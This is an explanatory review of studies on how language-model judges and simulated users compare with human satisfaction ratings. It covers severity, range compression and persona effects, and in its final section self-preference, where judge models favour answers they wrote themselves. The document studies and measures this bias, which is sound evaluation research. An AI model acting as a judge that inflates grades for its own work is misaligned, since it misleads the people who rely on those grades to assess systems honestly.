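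With so few people, those correlations are imprecise. For satisfaction, where one person's rating was missing, the 95% confidence interval for the highest correlation, 0.65, runs from about 0.33 to 0.83. The interval for the lowest, 0.18, runs from about −0.24 to 0.54, so there may be no relationship. Asking the same model to rate a conversation again doesn't correct its errors, because repeated ratings were nearly identical, with reliability of 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and at least 0.94 for the others.

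The strangest result was for comfort, which all five models tended to rate higher for people who had reported feeling less comfortable. Lockwood and colleagues conclude that the models confuse engagement with comfort, because a transcript shows that someone kept talking but not that the conversation felt odd. This is possible, since a person might talk to a robot at length because the experience is odd.

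A scoring mistake could produce the same result. If somebody had flipped people's answers once too often, or failed to flip them, every correlation on this item would change sign but otherwise look much like those on the other items. The average wouldn't reveal the mistake, because people averaged exactly 3, the middle of the scale, and flipping the scale leaves that average unchanged. The researchers also ran the models on invented conversations, from hostile to happy, and report a perfect negative correlation between happiness and the strangeness item. They count this as a second case of the reversal, but a negative correlation is expected if the score was for strangeness rather than comfort, since a happy conversation should seem less strange than a hostile one.

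The gap in level would remain even if such a mistake had been made. It also appeared in a pilot where four members of the researchers' lab talked to a different robot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rated the strangeness of the conversation 3.5 on average, while the model rated it 1.25. On satisfaction and enjoyment, the people and the model both averaged 4.5. Four people are far too few to generalise from.

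### Customers and programmers with their own problems

Unlike role-players, real customers lose money if the agent gets their refund wrong. Companies mostly want to know about these customers, and two studies compared models' ratings with ratings from real customers.

*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* compared GPT-4.1's estimates of overall satisfaction with the ratings customers gave at the end of 385 chats with a consumer-goods company. The estimates correlated with the customers' ratings at 0.65 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.71). GPT-4.1 rated satisfaction lower than the customer did in 176 chats and higher in 140, but its average rating was within a hundredth of a point of the customers' average.

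Dimension Labs ran the study using its own software and has an interest in the result. It also reports that the correlation rises to 0.914 without the 83 chats where the model was off by two points or more. The increase is little evidence of the model's accuracy, because removing the worst errors would raise the correlation for almost any rater.

The researchers read all 83 misses. The model's rating was too high in 39 of them, and in 23 of those the assistant had been fluent and courteous without finishing the job. One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack and got general guidance instead. The model estimated a 4 and the customer gave a 1. The model's rating was too low in the other 44, and in 29 of those the chat had ended without a solution but the customer was happy with how the company handled it. A customer whose order had arrived with a large bag missing gave a 5 after the assistant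 took down the details, while the model estimated a 2.

The evidence that models rate more harshly than users is clearer for programming sessions. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied people using OpenHands, an AI agent that writes and fixes code. Each time the agent stopped, the chat window asked the user to rate its performance from one to five stars. Users rated about 5% of sessions, or 1,747 in total, and gave an average of 4.07 stars. The researchers then gave the full session logs to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 and had each model predict the users' ratings.

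All three models tended to be "more pessimistic than users", and o3 rarely gave a 5. They were also poor at telling satisfied users from dissatisfied ones, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.23. Their predictions were off by 1.7 to 2.05 stars on average. Because users' average rating was 4.07, a program that gave every session five stars would have been off by only 0.93. That is a smaller error than the 1.02 of the best model that Chen and colleagues trained themselves, even though that model had a correlation of 0.29 and the program could not distinguish between users at all. Average error alone is therefore a bad way to choose a rater when most users are satisfied.

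The paper doesn't explain why the model ratings were lower than users' ratings. The logs contain everything the agent did, including failed commands and abandoned approaches, which a user who got working code may never have looked at. Users who rate their sessions may also differ from those who don't, although the researchers found that rated and unrated sessions were mostly similar, except that users wrote more messages in the rated ones.

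### Newer models, onlookers and users

Most of the models discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier. Some studies from later in 2026 tested newer models, and the studies' results depend heavily on whose ratings the models had to match.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports the closest agreement. Language models played customers talking to service agents, and three people who had not taken part rated 150 of the conversations. Ratings by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 correlated with the panel's at 0.85, and those by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.83. The researchers estimate that 0.85 is the highest correlation people could reach with each other, so the models agreed with the panel about as well as another person could.

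But that person would also be an onlooker. Nobody in the study had a problem that needed solving, and the panel's satisfaction was not a useful sign of whether the agent had completed the customer's task. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations the panel found satisfying, compared with 57.3% of all conversations in the sample. Among the agents that the researchers had deliberately weakened, the panel gave its highest rating (4.6 out of 7) to one whose conversation was cut off partway through the task. A real customer would presumably have noticed the problem, either during the chat or afterwards.

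*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* has the same limitation. Models played both the customer and the booking assistant. Two judge models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, then picked the more satisfying of two conversations, and human annotators did the same for 175 pairs. Excluding ties, the annotators agreed with the judges 76.3% of the time and with each other 65.1% of the time. Including ties, these figures fell to 59.0% and 47.4%, partly because annotators rated 22% of pairs about equal, while Gemma 4 almost never did.

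Choices between two conversations can't show how severe a judge is, because a judge who takes a point off everything still makes the same choices. But both models in the study also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the assistant adapted to the customer's personality. When the assistant had no information about that personality, Gemma 4's ratings averaged 1.38 and GPT-5-mini's averaged 3.06 for the same conversations. Compared with almost any human average, Gemma 4 would look much more severe than GPT-5-mini.

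Agreement with users is lower. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) took 800 cases from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant. In each case, a user had seen two answers to the same message, and had either picked one or asked for the second. When users had asked for a second answer, the researchers treated it as the better one. Judge models had to identify the answer the user preferred. Without information about the user, 18 general-purpose models were right 55% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both got about 64%, and Kimi K3 about 62%. Ten human annotators averaged 83%.

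This is a harder task than telling a delighted customer from a furious one, so the low scores don't contradict the 0.65 in the customer-care study. People had also checked the cases before the researchers used them, which may have favoured cases that an onlooker can judge correctly. Even so, onlookers and models had the same text, and the models did far worse. The models did worst when the answers differed in how well their style suited the user, averaging 54% while people averaged 81%. Letting the models reason for longer didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5's score fell from 64% to 59%.

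An earlier benchmark from the same project, *UXBench* (2026), tested whether judge models could predict real users' likes and dislikes. According to Hong and colleagues, it found that leading models systematically overestimate the quality of an interaction, the opposite of the result with the programmers.

Spoken conversations are even harder to rate, at least for small models. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had four openly available models score 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who had rated how well the conversation went. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the participants' ratings was 0.32. Given two conversations chosen to differ modestly in how well they went, the models picked the more successful one less than 70% of the time, while always picking the longer one was right 61% of the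 time. One model, Qwen2.5, consistently underestimated how well the conversations had gone. The models agreed poorly even with raters who had not taken part in the conversations. On 200 phone calls about flight bookings, human raters agreed with each other 84% of the time on which agent had handled the task better, but most of the models did no better than always picking the shorter call, which was right 65% of the time.

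### Are models severe on outcomes and lenient on experience?

Zhou and colleagues describe judge models as lenient about the quality of an interaction but conservative about whether the task succeeded. If this were generally true, it would reconcile many conflicting results and explain why the Rufus twins rated their products lower than people did but did not rate the assistant lower. Companies would also know which scores to raise and which to lower.

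| Study | Who had the conversation | Whose ratings the model had to match | The model's point of view | Model's level compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | People playing customers | The same people | Outside, answering the customer's survey | Higher on experience, slightly lower on task success |
| Lockwood and colleagues | Older adults and a robot | The same adults, and experts for quality | The robot | Higher on three items, lower on enjoyment |
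| *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* | Real customers | The same customers | Outside | About equal |
| Chen and colleagues | Real programmers | The same programmers | Outside | Lower |
| Züfle and colleagues | Pairs of strangers | The same strangers | Outside | Lower for one model |
| Bodhwani and colleagues | Models playing customers | Onlookers | Outside or as a shopper | Not compared |
| Hong and colleagues | Real users | The same users' choices | Outside | Choices can't show it |
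| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Models on both sides | Onlookers' choices | Outside | Choices can't show it |

Several results fit the pattern that models rate manner higher and outcomes lower than users do. GPT-5.1's ratings fit it, although the gap on outcomes is only 0.15 points. Models also rated the coding agent's performance lower than the programmers did, and performance depends mostly on whether the code worked. In customer care, the errors that the researchers could explain came mainly from models giving too much credit for good manners and too little to contacts that ended without a solution.

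Three results don't fit this explanation. Four of the five models rated enjoyment lower than the older adults did, although enjoyment is about as pure a rating of experience as exists. Qwen2.5 gave low ratings to conversations between strangers, where there was no task to fail. The Rufus twins also didn't rate the assistant noticeably more enjoyable or trustworthy than people did, as they should have if this explanation were right.

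A rule that models are severe on outcomes would also have predicted only half of the customer-care misses. The customer's problem was unsolved in both groups of misses, but GPT-4.1 marked the assistant down for this in only one. The model also did not clearly separate ratings of the outcome from ratings of the assistant's handling. Its scores for the two correlated at 0.84 across 3,310 sessions, much more closely than either correlated with customers' own ratings.

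How satisfied people were predicts whether models rate too high or too low better than the question's topic does. All four questions in the robot study were about experience, yet the models were 0.93 points too high where people averaged 3.00, 0.60 too high at 3.20, 0.51 too high at 3.29 and 0.33 too low at 4.00. Users averaged 4.5 for the products in the Rufus study and 4.07 for the coding agent, and models rated both lower. Range compression, in which models' ratings vary less than people's, would produce this pattern, and it also appeared in the Rufus twins' ratings. It would also produce both groups of customer-care errors, since any error on a 1 must be too high and any error on a 5 too low. Zhou and colleagues' result could have the same cause if people rated task success high and human-likeness low. To rule out range compression, researchers would need to test whether models still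 rate the outcome lower than people do in sessions where people disliked the outcome but enjoyed the conversation.

A judge model's ratings also depend on what it gets to read. Bodhwani and colleagues gave the same models two sets of instructions. When a model acted as a shopper and saw only the conversation, the agent had failed in 32.7% of the conversations the model found satisfying, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. When it acted as a supervisor and also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the company's systems, the agent had failed in 20.0% of the conversations it found satisfying. Models may therefore seem "severe on outcomes" partly because they could see the evidence of failure, as the coding judges could.

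The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that models underestimate how odd it feels to talk to a machine. GPT-5.1's most striking error in the customer-service study was on human-likeness. The largest error in the robot study was on comfort, with the same gap in the pilot. In both studies, people experienced things that are missing from a transcript or tidied up in it. The older adults sat in front of a robot and waited for it to answer. The customers saw the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool use in the chat window, which some found long-winded. The errors may reflect a limit of transcripts rather than of language models, because Müller and colleagues found that human annotators were also unreliable on humanness and rapport. Neither the customer-service study nor the robot study had outside raters judge the same transcripts, so it is unclear whether people would make the same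 mistake.

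## Lower ratings, narrower ratings and generous people

If users give a product 4.5 on average and a model gives it 3.97, the model may rate products too low in general, it may give nearly everything about a 4, or it may be right about a product that users overrate. Sun and colleagues called their twins "conservative", which could mean any of these. Adding half a point would correct the scores in the first case, but in the second it would further inflate the scores of bad products.

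### Harsh raters and habitual raters

Severity is a tendency to give lower scores than a reference rater for the same thing, and leniency is the opposite. In the simplest case, the gap *c* is the same for every product:

model = human − *c*

One simple version of range compression, in which a rater's scores vary less than people's, assumes that the rater has a habitual value, *a*, and moves away from it less than people do:

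model = *a* + *k* × (human − *a*)

Here *k* is the share of people's distance from *a* that remains in the rater's answers. With *k* = 1 the rater matches people exactly, and with *k* = 0 it always answers *a*.

Suppose *a* is 3.7 and *k* is 0.35. For a product that people rate 4.5 on average, the model's average is 3.7 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 3.98. For one that people rate 3.2, it is 3.7 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 3.53. The model rates the first product about half a point lower than people do and the second about a third of a point higher. The table compares the model with a rater whose scores are always 0.53 points too low.

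| People's average | Constant severity of 0.53 | Compression towards 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| 3.7 | 3.17 | 3.70 |
| 3.2 | 2.67 | 3.53 |
| 2.5 | 1.97 | 3.28 |

The top row is the shopping study, which fits both explanations. Many other values of *a* and *k* would match the twins' 3.97 just as closely (*a* = 3 and *k* = 0.65 also gives 3.98), so the match is not evidence for compression.

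### What the spread of ratings shows

There is slightly more evidence about the spread of ratings. The standard deviation of the twins' ratings was 0.65 times that of people's ratings (0.59 against 0.91). In the robot study by Lockwood and colleagues, the ratio was 0.64 (0.72 against 1.12).

It is tempting to read *k* straight off these ratios, but that only works if the model's ratings follow people's perfectly. Otherwise some of the model's spread has nothing to do with how satisfied each person was. The slope that links individual ratings is the ratio multiplied by the correlation *r*:

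*k* = *r* × (model's standard deviation ÷ people's standard deviation)

With a ratio of 0.65, a *k* of 0.35 requires a correlation of about 0.54. The robot study's correlations for satisfaction, enjoyment and interest ranged from 0.18 to 0.72, which gives slopes between roughly 0.12 and 0.46, so 0.35 is plausible for that study. The shopping study has no published correlation to check it against.

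The formula fits the robot study's averages less well. People averaged 3.20 for interest and 4.00 for enjoyment, so the formula predicts that the models' average would rise by 0.28 points between the two questions, but it fell from 3.80 to 3.67. The models' averages were nearly the same for both questions, as they would be if *k* were about zero. Each question might have its own habitual value, but the formula could then fit almost any result.

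Narrow ratings aren't always a mistake, either. Suppose a judge model is told only that a customer had a routine session, and that after such sessions half of customers give a 5, 30% give a 4 and 20% give a 2. The best single guess for each customer is the average, 4.1. Those guesses have no spread, but their average is right. In general, the spread of well-calibrated guesses is *r* times the spread of people's ratings, where *r* is the correlation between the two. At the robot study's correlation of 0.54, the models' ratings should have had 0.54 times the spread of people's ratings, so they were, if anything, too spread out for how well they predicted each person's rating.

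A rater distorts the average when it centres its ratings on a habitual value, here 3.7, whatever the product. A good guesser centres its guesses on what people usually say about that particular product, so the twins' narrow spread can't explain the half-point gap by itself. Simulated users also serve a different purpose from judges, because a judge should make its best guess about each person, while forty twins should differ from each other about as much as forty people do.

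Compression towards a fixed value is still a hypothesis, and it could be tested with a product that people dislike. If people rate the product 2.5 on average and the twins rate it about 2, the hypothesis is wrong and the twins consistently rate lower than people do. A twin average of about 3.3 would instead rule out a constant downward shift. The shopping study's other questions offer a weaker test. If people also averaged about 4.5 for enjoyment and trust, twins that tend to give 3.7 should have rated those half a point lower too, and a gap that size would probably have been statistically significant.

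To test whether a model has a habitual value, researchers have to compare its average ratings for whole products with people's averages. Sorting sessions by the user's rating doesn't work, because the model will almost certainly rate the 1s too high and the 5s too low even if it has no habitual value. People's ratings are partly random, and the model can't predict the random part.

### Why a model that has to give a number answers 3

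The best data on many products comes from market research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys of 9,300 Americans about ideas for personal care products. In each survey, 150 to 400 participants rated how likely they were to buy one product on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each participant's demographic details and a picture of the product idea, and asked the same question.

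When the models had to reply with a number, they mostly replied 3. They sometimes gave a 2 or a 4 and almost never a 1 or a 5, while most people gave a 4 or a 5. GPT-4o averaged 2.96 and people averaged 4.0. Prompts that pushed the models towards the top of the scale made their distribution of ratings slightly more realistic but made the models worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones.

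Maier and colleagues then let the models answer in a sentence or two and converted the text to a rating. Their method, semantic-similarity rating, uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers wrote a reference statement for each of the five points on the scale, from unlikely to buy to likely to buy, and measured how similar the model's answer was to each. They subtracted the lowest similarity from all five and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

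For example, suppose an answer's similarities to the five statements are 0.30, 0.34, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.44. Subtracting the lowest, 0.30, from each leaves 0, 0.04, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.14. These total 0.50, so the answer counts as 0% of a 1, 8% of a 2, 24% of a 3, 40% of a 4 and 28% of a 5, for an average of 3.88. The researchers averaged the result over six sets of reference statements.

They scored each method on distribution similarity and correlation attainment. Distribution similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's and people's ratings, so 1 means the distributions are identical. Correlation attainment compares the correlation between the model's and people's average ratings for each product with the correlation between two halves of the human sample.

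| How the model answered | Distribution similarity, GPT-4o | Correlation attainment, GPT-4o | Distribution similarity, Gemini | Correlation attainment, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a number | 0.26 | 82% | 0.39 | 80% |
| In words, which the same model turned into a number | 0.72 | 85% | 0.59 | 92% |
| In words, with semantic-similarity rating | 0.88 | 90% | 0.80 | 91% |

Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from letting it answer in words. Its written answers contained more information about the products than its ratings of 3 did. Its average rating also rose to 3.77, so the question format caused most of its apparent severity.

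The last step is less impressive than it looks because similarity rating spreads each answer over up to four points of the scale, which widens the overall distribution whether or not the model identifies which people are keen. When the researchers left out demographic details, Gemini's distribution matched people's even better (0.91), but its correlation attainment fell from 92% to 50%. A realistic distribution is therefore poor evidence that a model's ratings reflect the product. The researchers, who work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and for Colgate-Palmolive, also tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new ones. It worked about as well on a question about relevance, but they didn't test it on satisfaction.

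This study also has the strongest evidence against the compression hypothesis. GPT-4o's ratings of each product varied too little, but with similarity rating its product averages were more spread out than people's (standard deviation 0.31). It rated the less attractive products lower than people did, when a habitual rater should have rated them higher. Maier and colleagues give the spread of people's averages as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another. If it is 0.2, *k* is about 1.1. When GPT-4o gave numbers directly, *k* was about 0.4 if it saw the picture but about 1.6 if it read a text description. So the same model can compress or exaggerate the differences between products, depending on how the researcher shows the product and asks the question. The evidence isn't decisive, because people liked nearly all of these products about equally, and none had an average near 2.5.

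### Personas with typical opinions

Models other than GPT-4o also give narrow ratings, and they do so on subjects other than shopping. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees in a psychometric audit, which checks whether a set of answers behaves like a real measurement. The employees had answered 68 questions about organisational change and their engagement and performance at work. Each model received profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and job, and filled in the questionnaire for each one.

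Within a questionnaire, the models' answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for people. Models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did and the midpoint 17 percentage points more often. Their average answer was 0.49 points lower. The median model's answers also varied only 55% as much between respondents as people's did on a typical performance question, and 47% as much on engagement questions. This happened even though the prompt told the models to use the whole scale.

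Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently a questionnaire's items agree, was higher for the models than for people in 79% of cases. A new satisfaction questionnaire tested on simulated users may therefore look more reliable than it will be with customers.

Part of the problem is that a model has to give one answer. If it gives a 4 a probability of 50% and a 5 a probability of 35% for every persona, and always picks the most likely answer, every persona will answer 4. A follow-up study, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), tested 14 models that return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. Averaged over respondents, those probabilities were much closer to the distribution of people's answers than rounded answers from the same models were. But picking the most likely answer can't be the whole explanation. When Maier and colleagues raised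 the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.5 to 1.5, GPT-4o's distribution similarity rose only from 0.26 to 0.29, so the model must have put nearly all its probability on 3.

All 14 models' probabilities also predicted a person's answers less accurately than the answer frequencies of other employees did. The profiles may have contained too little relevant information, since a statistical model that the researchers fitted to other employees' profiles and answers improved on those frequencies by only 1%. Among text-generating models, the latest release resembled the human sample less than an earlier one did in five of ten product lines.

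In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) offer an explanation for why personas are so alike. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 people from 28 countries who had answered the European Social Survey. Each description covered 31 attributes, such as age, health, income and personal values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions that the same people had answered.

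The attributes predicted 19% of the variation in people's answers but 70% of the variation in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Two retired women who both say that nature matters to them may feel differently about climate change for reasons that no persona mentions. The models gave both women the typical answer for such a person. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for the profile, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the answer of the person described. Asking GPT-5-mini again didn't reproduce the differences between individuals, since its answers varied only 12% as much from run to run as answers vary among people with similar profiles.

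This is close to the behaviour of the good guesser described above, and it suits a judge better than a simulated user. It also differs from compression. GPT-5-mini's answers had 62% of the variance of people's and Gemini's had 87%, but on six of the 15 questions Gemini's answers varied more than people's did. Both models gave their most common answer for about 46% of personas, compared with 30% for people, so a model can repeat one answer too often and still spread the rest too widely.

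The models' averages were off by about half of people's standard deviation, but the direction depended on the question. Both models overstated people's interest in politics and understated their support for teaching children obedience. On satisfaction with life as a whole, the question closest to this subject, the models' averages were almost exactly right (0.09 standard deviations too low for Gemini and 0.02 too high for GPT-5-mini). If models had a general tendency to report low satisfaction, it should have appeared here. They still gave their most common answer for 45% and 42% of personas, compared with 27% for people.

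Each shopping twin could draw on its own session as well as a profile. Even so, over-determination would explain why a twin keeps answering "somewhat satisfied".

### How generous people are

All these comparisons treat people's ratings as the standard, but people can give high ratings even when they fail a task. Sauro's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* analysed 19,576 task attempts in usability tests, each followed by a rating of ease or satisfaction. Participants failed 5,594 times. They gave the highest possible rating after 14% of those failures, and at least 70% of the maximum after about a third.

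Only 2.8% of participants who succeeded made the opposite mistake and gave the lowest rating. The ratings were still informative, since 83% of people who gave the top rating had completed the task, compared with 22% of those who gave the lowest. On five-point scales, 9% of people who failed gave a 5 and 17% gave a 1, so most gave a rating in between.

Sauro's main explanation is that users often don't know they have failed. Someone who books a flight for the wrong day may be delighted and give a high rating. Calling that rating generous is a little unfair, because the user rated the experience they thought they had.

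People may also give higher ratings because they want to please the researcher. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, interviewed 450 men in Bangalore who were either university students or auto rickshaw drivers. In one experiment, the interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones, said that one of them used "my new player", and asked which looked better. Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's phone as the other one. When the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator, rickshaw drivers were about five times as likely to prefer the interviewer's phone as the other one. They preferred the foreign interviewer's video even when the researchers made it obviously worse.

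The Bangalore ratings came from face-to-face conversations with someone who claimed to have made the product, often across a wide social gap. The shoppers rated Amazon's Rufus in a survey on a computer. Chang and Krosnick (2010) randomly assigned people to answer questions on a computer or over an intercom with an interviewer, and those at the computer adjusted their answers less to sound good. Politeness probably added less to the shoppers' 4.5 than to the Bangalore ratings, though it may have added something.

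The shoppers had also chosen the products themselves. People may talk themselves into liking what they have picked, or they may have picked it because they already liked it. A rating taken only after the choice can't distinguish between these explanations. Having shoppers rate several products before and after choosing one would at least show whether the chosen product's rating rises more than the others.

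### Could the lower rating be the better one?

Maier and colleagues suggest that simulated consumers have less positivity bias than people, because the simulated consumers' average product ratings were lower and more spread out. If so, a model's lower score would be a reason to distrust the survey rather than the model. But they compared the models only with people's survey answers, not with sales. A model that exaggerated the faults of unpopular products would have produced the same figures.

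Whether a lower rating is more accurate also depends on what it is meant to measure. Suppose Dana gives her hiking jacket a 5, while a judge model, given the product page, rates it 3 because it is only water-resistant. Dana sends the jacket back the first time it rains. The 3 was the better guide to whether the jacket did its job, but it was two points off as an estimate of Dana's survey answer.

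A model can't know better than Dana how satisfied she was on the day she bought the jacket. She was happy with it, mistakenly or not, and satisfaction is usually defined by the user's responses, not by facts about the fabric. The same is true of most of the failed tasks in Sauro's data. A team should want to know that users are pleased with the wrong flight, but it should record that as a failure and leave the satisfaction score unchanged.

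The reply is weaker when people give high ratings out of politeness. A driver who says he prefers the visibly worse video may not actually prefer it. His report would then differ from his actual response, which is what satisfaction refers to. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė admit to a similar problem, since they can't tell how much the employees in their study exaggerated their own performance. In such cases, a lower estimate could in principle be closer to what people really felt.

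A lower average isn't enough to show this. If half of the customers are polite and half are sincere, a model that takes half a point off everyone's rating is wrong about both groups. The model would have to give lower scores to the polite customers, and those scores would have to predict better than the customers' own ratings something that politeness doesn't affect, such as whether they return the product or use the assistant again. None of the studies described so far has tested this, so there is no good reason yet to prefer the twins' 3.97 to the shoppers' 4.5.

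Many decisions don't depend on whether people are too generous or the model is too severe. A team that wants to know whether version B of an assistant is better than version A can use either's ratings, as long as the rater is equally generous or severe about both versions. Compression is a bigger problem. If people rate the versions 4.5 and 4.0, a rater with a *k* of 0.35 turns the half-point difference into 0.18 points. Even allowing for the narrower spread of the twins' ratings, the team would need about 3.4 times as many simulated users as people to detect the difference. Simulated users are cheap enough to make that possible, but if the model rates one version higher because of its style, adding more of them will only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

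## Self-preference in model judges and how it is measured

A judge model that favors a particular style is a bigger problem when it wrote one of the versions it is judging. A company that uses the same model to run its assistant and to grade it may get grades that are too high. High grades count as self-preference only if the judge gives lower grades to equally good work by others. This is hard to establish because a judge that mostly picks its own answers may have written better ones.

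In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, compare its own answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. QwQ-32B picked its own answers 93.0% of the time. Three outside models compared the same answers and picked QwQ-32B's 92.4% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B picked them over its own 87.6% of the time. If the outside models were right about quality, self-preference accounts for less than one percentage point of QwQ-32B's 93.0%.

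### Recognition and familiarity

Nobody tells a judge model which answer is its own, so early researchers asked how it could favour that answer. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models recognise their own text. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person.

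Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of quality, so they compared the judges with each other. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summaries 60% of the vote against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gave its own 55% against GPT-4's, the two shares would add up to 115%. If the judges agreed about every pair, the shares would add up to 100%. The actual shares also added up to more than 100%, which the researchers took as evidence of self-preference.

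But a judge that can't tell the summaries apart would produce the same result. If GPT-4's summaries were better in 80% of pairs and GPT-3.5 chose at random, GPT-4 would choose its own summary in 80% of pairs and GPT-3.5 would choose its own in 50%. The shares would add up to 130%, although neither model favoured itself. GPT-3.5 was in fact quite unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, it changed its choice in 58% of pairs, compared with 89% for Llama 2 and 25% for GPT-4.

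GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. After training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time. Across trained and untrained versions, the models that recognised their own summaries better also favoured them more, and the relationship was roughly linear. "Recognise" here means only that the model correctly answers a question about authorship. Panickssery and colleagues don't claim that the models have any notion of themselves.

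A correlation can't show that recognition causes the preference, so the researchers also labelled each summary with a model's name as its author, sometimes falsely. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own name. On the other collection, and for Llama 2, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a simpler explanation, which is that judges favour familiar text whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which can be part of a word). If the words that actually appear had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

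perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives the words of a four-word reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the reply's perplexity is about 2.8. If each word had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Models generate text by choosing words they give a high probability, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

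Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Four of the six judge models they could analyse favoured low-perplexity answers (those the judge found more predictable) more strongly than people did. For most of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. If low perplexity fully explains self-preference, the name is misleading, because the judge would favour any model that writes the way it does. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which showed the largest self-preference in their study.

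### Measures that correct for quality

GPT-4's result in that study also depends heavily on the choice of measure. The table gives counts for the pairs in which GPT-4 wrote one of the answers.

| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

Wataoka and colleagues compared how often GPT-4 agreed with people in each row:

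bias = P(judge picks its own | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other | people preferred the other)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs in the first row and 42.5% in the second, so its bias was 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.52, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. Although this score is large, GPT-4 picked its own answer in 89.9% of all these pairs, only 2.3 percentage points more than the 87.6% in which people picked it.

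The first figure is so large mainly because people nearly always preferred GPT-4's answer. Suppose that answer is better in 95% of pairs, and that people pick the worse answer 10% of the time and the judge does so 5% of the time, regardless of who wrote it. In many of the pairs where people preferred the other answer, they would be mistaken and the judge would be right to disagree. A judge with no self-preference would therefore have a measured bias of about 0.61. GPT-4 may have favoured its own answers, but 0.52 isn't good evidence that it did.

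*Beyond the Surface* uses the simpler comparison, between the judge's choices and a "gold" judgement that stands in for true quality:

gap = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the gold judges pick it

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer over the one from Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the gold judges picked Qwen's answer 54.5% of the time. That gap of −2.2 points shows no sign of self-preference. A reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5-32B picked its own answer 53.8% of the time, against 49.0% for the gold judges, a gap of +4.8 points. These gaps come from 500 prompts. If a judge disagrees with the gold judges on a quarter of them, the margin of error is about 4.4 points either way, so the first gap could easily be chance and the second is only just larger than the margin.

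The gold judges were three language models voting by majority. In a check on 100 pairs, they picked one model's answer 66% of the time, and people picked it 63% of the time. But they agreed with people on only 74 of the pairs, so the totals were similar partly by chance. If all three models share a preference that people don't have, the gap won't include any self-preference that comes from it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested whether style affects the gap by having another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same style. In one pairing, the gap for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (before training to follow instructions) fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and for Llama-3.1-70B it fell from 3.3 to 1.4. This fits the familiarity explanation, because rewriting removes much of what makes a model's text recognisable or predictable to it.

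Questions with a correct answer make gold judges unnecessary. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks. They counted self-preference as harmful only when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right:

harmful self-preference = times the judge picks its own wrong answer ÷ times its own answer is wrong and the other is right

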